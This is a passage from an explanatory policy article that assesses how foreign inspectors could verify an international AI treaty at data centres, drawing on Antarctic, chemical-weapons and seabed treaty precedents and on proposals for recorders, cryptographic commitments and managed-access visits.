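Seeing a generator at an Antarctic station does not help an inspector's country build one, and the model is probably in the maker's catalogue anyway.

A copy of a model's weights, however, is as good as the original. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit network link in about 13 minutes. The owner would still have its own copy, so it might not notice the theft. Even if the thief returned the drive, the owner would struggle to prove that no other copy existed. Unlike an army, which can move a missile once a rival has found it, a firm can only train a better model and wait for the stolen one to become outdated.

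Methods are even easier to carry away, because an inspector can remember them. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. According to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, a large data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity. If both figures hold, a rival that learned a year's worth of methods could match a one-gigawatt site with a third of the capacity, saving about $25 billion. The real gain would be smaller, since rivals would pick up many of the methods anyway from published papers and staff who change jobs.

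How much an inspection would add to these risks depends on how well firms already guard their weights, and there is little public evidence about that. Scher and Thiergart, citing a 2024 study of weight security, warned that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop. Some AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets them process data without revealing it. Harack said in April 2026 that it might be foolhardy to rely on current versions if the United States or China tried hard to break them.

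Harack also reported that developers generally let outside evaluators query a model but not examine its weights, training data or algorithms. Firms therefore withhold much of what a foreign inspector would want to see, even from evaluators they have invited.

Poor security would weaken the case against admitting inspectors, because a firm has less to lose from a visit if a rival state's intelligence service can already steal its model weights over the internet. But not every state that joined a treaty would have an intelligence service capable of this, and a firm that had spent heavily on keeping hackers out would be reluctant to create another route for theft.

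### Why looking would reveal less

Computing is an extreme case of dual use. A data centre's owner can use the same chips to train a forbidden model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and the chips look the same in both cases. Power use might offer a clue, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify a job this way if a state were trying to disguise it.

A breach could also be over quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 AI chips. Each H100 can perform up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the whole site worked on one run at 40 per cent of that rate, it would pass the strictest limit in about 14 minutes and the loosest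 in about ten days.

If inspectors visited each data centre as rarely as they visit the average Antarctic station, they would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of arriving during a ten-day run.

The training run would leave a log and a finished model, but the owner could alter the log and send the model's weights elsewhere before the inspectors arrived. An engineer could also replace the program in minutes.

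The owner could also divide the work between sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, which together could do a training run that needs 100,000. They expect such distributed training to become feasible, and think a state determined to cheat could easily afford it even if it cost 30 per cent more. Inspectors at any one site would see only a modest cluster of chips doing part of the job.

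The people responsible may not be at the site either. A user in one country can rent chips in another and control them over the internet. Inspectors at the data centre would then have to find out who that user was and which government should answer for the work.

### Who would have to let inspectors in?

Most Antarctic stations belong to national programmes, so a government that joins the treaty is mainly opening its own buildings to inspection. AI data centres mostly belong to companies and are on territory where a state's authority is not in dispute. The company using the chips may not own them. At New Carlisle in Indiana, for example, Amazon could let inspectors into the server hall, but the models would belong to Anthropic. Epoch AI notes that such arrangements are often secret, so inspectors might not know whose consent they needed.

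A government that signed a treaty would therefore need the power to make companies comply. In the United States, the Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that federal safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to admit them. A judge can grant one under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence that the firm has done anything wrong. Such warrants would suit routine visits to known data centres.

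Trade secrets raise a separate problem, because the law protects them only while they remain secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation for disclosing its trade secrets. For a leading AI model, that compensation could be enormous, and it would not restore the firm's lead.

In China, the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A government joining a treaty could remove such obstacles, but only if it was willing to change or override its own rules. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, but they warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical limits do.

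### How chemical inspectors protect trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that private companies can tolerate foreign inspectors. Chemical firms feared for their trade secrets too, and their trade associations helped negotiators find rules the firms could accept. In a challenge inspection, the suspected state must allow as much access as it can, taking account of its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show another way that it is complying.

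The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 applies these rules to American companies. If a firm refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The act also lets firms seek compensation from the US government for harm the inspectors cause.

The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention itself does not contain. A similar exception in an AI treaty could keep inspectors out of every military data centre.

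Chemical inspectors also have a technical advantage, because they can set their equipment to report only whether a listed chemical is present, which keeps the rest of a company's recipe hidden. A model's weights do not show in a comparable way whether a firm used too much computing to train it. Inspectors would need to check the history of the training run, which could reveal the firm's methods unless they had a way to check it without seeing those methods.

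| | Antarctic station | Chemical plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual owner | A government | A company | A company, sometimes with another as the user |
| Evidence of a breach | A weapon or military installation | A listed chemical or its traces | A record of forbidden computing |
| How easily staff could remove it | Slowly, if it is large or fixed | Quickly, though traces may remain | In minutes, if it is only on computers |
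| Main secret at risk | Usually little | Production methods | Weights, methods and customers' data |

Biotechnology is a less encouraging precedent. Harack and colleagues explain that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system partly because offensive and defensive work are so hard to tell apart. Inspectors would have had to gather information on civilian companies, possibly including trade secrets. AI is closer to biotechnology than to chemicals in this respect, since inspectors can't tell whether work is forbidden without learning a lot about it.

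### The largest sites are easy to find

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification of large-scale computing into checking that declared uses follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The size of the largest data centres makes checking for undeclared uses much easier than finding a secret biological weapons laboratory, which could fit in a few rooms of an ordinary building.

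In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres, not many more than the roughly 80 stations in Antarctica. The data centres had 15.7 gigawatts of computing capacity in total, 28 per cent of it at the five largest. The largest, Colossus 2, had 1,246 megawatts. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

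Data centres are hard to disguise. Epoch AI looks for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and a substation, and compares what it finds with building permits and company statements. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, it found a large area of cleared land in satellite images and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, it came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

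Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States, where many local governments publish permits online. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more, but a treaty would have to cover places where developers publish much less.

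Smaller sites are harder to detect by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. They cite a test in which a computer program identified every data centre above that size and missed all those below it. At one megawatt, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel. At 100 kilowatts, the facility fits into a 12-metre container.

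These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state determined to conceal a facility might be able to hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger size would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a data centre on the seabed could in principle train a model on 100,000 H100s. Such a data centre would be so costly and slow to build that it would make sense only if secrecy was the main aim. Satellites would probably help reveal its construction, but inspectors would find the finished site much harder to detect.

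*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends protecting trade secrets during visits and inspecting only the largest clusters, which would keep the number of inspections manageable. But at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. If progress continues at close to that rate, developers will be able to use buildings that satellites can't pick out for work that once required one of the largest sites.

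## Which parts of the three treaties could an AI agreement use?

An AI agreement could use most features of the three treaties, but its inspectors would do a different job from observers in Antarctica, who look for breaches themselves. Inspectors at a data centre would mainly check that sealed equipment was recording what the chips did. Computers would then test the records without showing them to anyone. Nobody has yet built all of this equipment, and by late 2026 no government had publicly agreed to let another inspect its AI sites.

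### Entry at short notice

A data centre's staff could replace a program in minutes, so even a surprise visit would probably come too late to catch them. Short-notice visits would still help inspectors check things that take longer to change, such as how many chips are in the building, where the cables run and whether anyone has broken a seal.

Harack and colleagues would have inspectors examine all of a data centre's hardware once, at the start. After that, inspectors would return to check repairs, make a challenge inspection or carry out random checks. Between visits, cameras and motion sensors could show whether someone had opened a rack, without revealing what the chips were computing.

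Military sites would need a different rule, because armed forces want to keep secret where these sites are. One idea is to build a small data centre in a shipping container, let inspectors examine it at an agreed place, and then let its owner move it to an undisclosed location. Inspectors would get one thorough inspection before the move instead of the right to enter at any time, which the Antarctic Treaty gives them. Harack and colleagues list this proposal among the ideas that need more research.

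### National observers and reciprocity

The United States and China could each send their own observers to inspect the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. A treaty with many members would probably need an international inspectorate, which might struggle to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI firms may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate could reduce this problem by sending technicians to check seals and cables and hiring only a few AI specialists to write the tests.

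Antarctic observers may tell their government everything they see, but someone who had examined another state's training data might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI firm for several years. Harack and colleagues also consider making such people live in isolation for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

An AI agreement would have to define reciprocity more clearly than the Outer Space Treaty does. An equal number of visits would be unfair if one side had far more data centres, so each side could inspect the same share of the other's declared computing capacity. States with no large data centres would have nothing to open in return, but they could receive an inspectorate's findings without sending inspectors.

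When inspections are reciprocal, an unrelated dispute can also end them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how this happened under New START, a US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could properly check the other. Automatic recorders might keep working during such a dispute, unless the host switched them off.

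### Declarations, questions and reports

An AI agreement could adapt the advance notices that Antarctic states send one another into lists of hardware. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests modelling these lists on the inventories of nuclear material that the IAEA receives. Each data centre's operator would confidentially send an international body a list of the centre's chips, servers, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec considers this hard to achieve for now, because no such body exists. A public database of company announcements, patents and chip shipments would be much easier, since researchers could start one without anyone's permission.

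Inspectors could use an inventory only if they could tell one chip from another. Some chips contain a digital key that identifies them. A cheaper method is to stick glitter to the hardware and photograph the random pattern, which is very hard to copy. States would also need a reason to file their declarations on time, because many Antarctic states have neglected their reports. An AI agreement could make a late declaration automatic grounds for a visit.

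The Seabed Treaty's procedure would suit undeclared sites. A state that noticed an unexplained data centre in satellite images could ask who owned it, consult the owner's government and then propose a check. If AI companies could prove compliance without revealing their secrets, a compliant company would have much less reason to refuse a check than the owner of a secret but legal seabed installation, so a refusal would be more suspicious.

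The agreement should also protect satellites and other national technical means. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses that forbid interference with them and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. A ban on interference would therefore be new in a multilateral treaty.

Publishing a report on a data centre as detailed as the public Antarctic ones would help thieves and saboteurs. Inspectors could instead tell every party which site they had visited, what they had checked and whether it complied, and keep the evidence confidential. A plain verdict would be clearer than most Antarctic reports, but states that saw only the verdict would have to trust the tests behind it.

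### Checking computations without seeing them

Harack and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, designed such tests in 2025. Their scheme needs recorders in the owner's data centre. It also needs a second data centre, in a neutral country, that both sides help to secure.

The recorders would be devices attached to the network, simple enough for both sides to examine how they worked. Chips that train a large model work in groups called pods, and the chips within a pod exchange too much data to record in full. The recorders would therefore cover data that passes between pods and data that enters or leaves the building.

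Each recorder would save a full copy of the data for the owner and calculate a cryptographic commitment from it, which is a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work out the data from the string, and if the owner later changes even one character of the data, the string will no longer match it.

At first, only these strings leave the building. Later, the owner sends the encrypted data to the neutral data centre, where a computer recalculates the strings to confirm that the data are genuine. It then runs tests, such as adding up the operations used to train a model. Both sides can inspect the testing program, but some of the test questions stay secret so that the owner can't prepare for them. Both governments learn the result, and the computer deletes the data.

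The computer does not need to test every record. If a fraction *f* of the records comes from forbidden work and the computer tests *n* records at random, the chance that it picks at least one forbidden record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *f* is 1 per cent, testing 300 records gives a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one, however many records the owner holds. The test must still be able to identify that record as coming from forbidden work.

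Some newer AI chips could produce the commitments themselves, using their existing confidential computing features. Harack describes a demonstration of this technology in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected one another's code and ran it on private data from several organisations. The demonstration shows that willing partners can make such an exchange, but not that it would withstand a hostile intelligence service.

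The network recorders don't exist yet. Engineers would have to find out whether both sides could trust today's fast networking equipment, or whether slower equipment that they did trust would slow the chips down. Nobody has built the neutral data centre either, and Harack and colleagues know of no public solution for securing it against the most capable states. They think developers could produce the recorders after perhaps several months of focused work, but that the whole system would take a few years.

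Even a finished system would have gaps. It would reveal nothing about a hidden data centre that had no recorders, and it could not fully check a model that used the internet while it worked. Monitoring could also leak secrets. Someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second may be able to work out some of the data it is processing, so power sensors would have to report averages over longer periods.

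### A visit to a declared data centre

Managed access would let inspectors check the recorders without seeing everything around them. A site might have 280 racks of 72 chips, or 20,160 chips in all, each about as powerful as an Nvidia H100. If a treaty forbade training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the whole site would need about 72 days to reach that limit with its chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed.

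An inspectorate gives 24 hours' notice. Before the inspectors arrive, staff log off their computers and cover customers' names. The inspectors leave their phones at the door and tell a member of staff what to photograph.

| What the inspectors want to know | What they may do | What the host may keep hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips there? | Open racks they choose at random and compare serial numbers and glitter seals with earlier photographs | Screens and customers' names |
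| Does all traffic pass through the recorders? | Trace the cables from those racks | The data in the cables |
| Could a locked room hold many chips? | Read its electricity records and trace its power cables from outside | Everything in the room |
| Did any training run exceed the limit? | Choose which records the neutral data centre will test | Code, training data and model weights |

The inspectors open 53 racks, which takes about nine hours at ten minutes each. If the owner had secretly connected 14 racks to bypass the recorders, the inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of opening at least one of them. With only two such racks, the chance falls to 34 per cent, but the 144 chips in those racks would take more than 27 years to reach the treaty's limit. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, the same chips could reach it in about 100 days, and the inspectors would have to open many more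 racks.

The host refuses to unlock one room, saying it holds a military customer's equipment. It must then offer another way to show compliance, as a host must under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It provides a year of power-meter readings for the room, which never exceed 40 kilowatts. That is enough to run about 40 H100s, which would take about a century to reach 10²⁶ operations. The inspectors check that no other power cable enters the room and leave it closed.

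Finally, the inspectors choose records from the past year. A forbidden run would have used about a fifth of the site's computing capacity in that time, so 14 random records would have a 95 per cent chance of including part of it. The owner sends the records to the neutral data centre, and the treaty's members receive the verdict.

This visit goes well because the site is declared and the recorders are already in place. At a site without recorders, inspectors could still count chips and read meters, but they would have to ask for the logs and code that the owner most wants to protect.

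### Monitoring first, inspectors second

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring as the main check, with inspections as a backstop. A new organisation would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, as well as information volunteered by companies. They model this system on the 337-facility network that monitors for nuclear tests. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest data centres, and would visit other sites when a member asked or the data looked unusual.

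Unusual computing activity would also trigger challenge inspections automatically, so governments would not have to accuse one another. But an automatic trigger works best when a breach has a distinctive signal. A nuclear explosion usually does, whereas a jump in a data centre's power use could have many innocent causes. If a system checked 100 sites every month and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each time, it would send inspectors to about 12 innocent sites a year, or 120 if it checked 1,000 sites. Governments would therefore argue over how sensitive to make the trigger, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave for later work. A host could still refuse to let inspectors in, and other governments would then have to decide how to respond.

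### Can anyone count and cap AI?

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, published a much broader objection in July 2026. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that governments can count and cap weapons but not a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold the United States to its promises. They would rather deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud access. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing the argument about inventory, which has no bearing on whether it is right.)

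Harack and colleagues had already answered part of this objection in 2025. AI chips are physical and countable, and come from very few suppliers. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on these facts, because the United States can't keep chips from China without tracking where they go. The smuggling and cloud rentals they cite as evidence against a treaty are equally a problem for export controls.

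Dodge and Hochberg make a stronger case about how people use AI. Inspectors can verify a limit on training by measuring computing, but to verify a ban on phishing they would need a test that judged what the model wrote. The warning about cheating is also persuasive, although recorders would make a treaty less dependent on Chinese courts if China agreed to install them.

The two sides disagree more about what could be verified in future than about what can be verified now. Harack and colleagues accept that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but think they could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then.

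### What access exists at the end of 2026?

Most existing outside access to AI companies is voluntary or based on domestic law. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and an outside auditor but can't be enforced in court. Illinois has adopted a requirement for outside audits of AI developers.

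The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, request access to source code, and fine firms that refuse. These powers apply to American companies because they want to sell in Europe. But the EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, and it doesn't let one government inspect another.

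An auditor's approval may reassure the government that required the audit, but it reassures a rival much less. China would have little reason to trust an American auditor whom Washington might pressure, or who never saw a military project. Harack and colleagues describe a possible way to link the two kinds of checking. National regulators would inspect their own companies, and an international body would assess the regulators, much as in civil aviation. Companies would not have to admit foreign inspectors, but other states would get less reliable information.

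In September the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel resembles the consultation stage of the Seabed Treaty, but it lacks the treaty's steps that could lead to an inspection.

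Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Neither government announced a way to check the other's compliance, and Harack and colleagues expect verification to be hardest for military AI.

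Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. For now, the United States is doing more to deny China computing power, as Dodge and Hochberg recommend, than to negotiate a right to see how China uses it.
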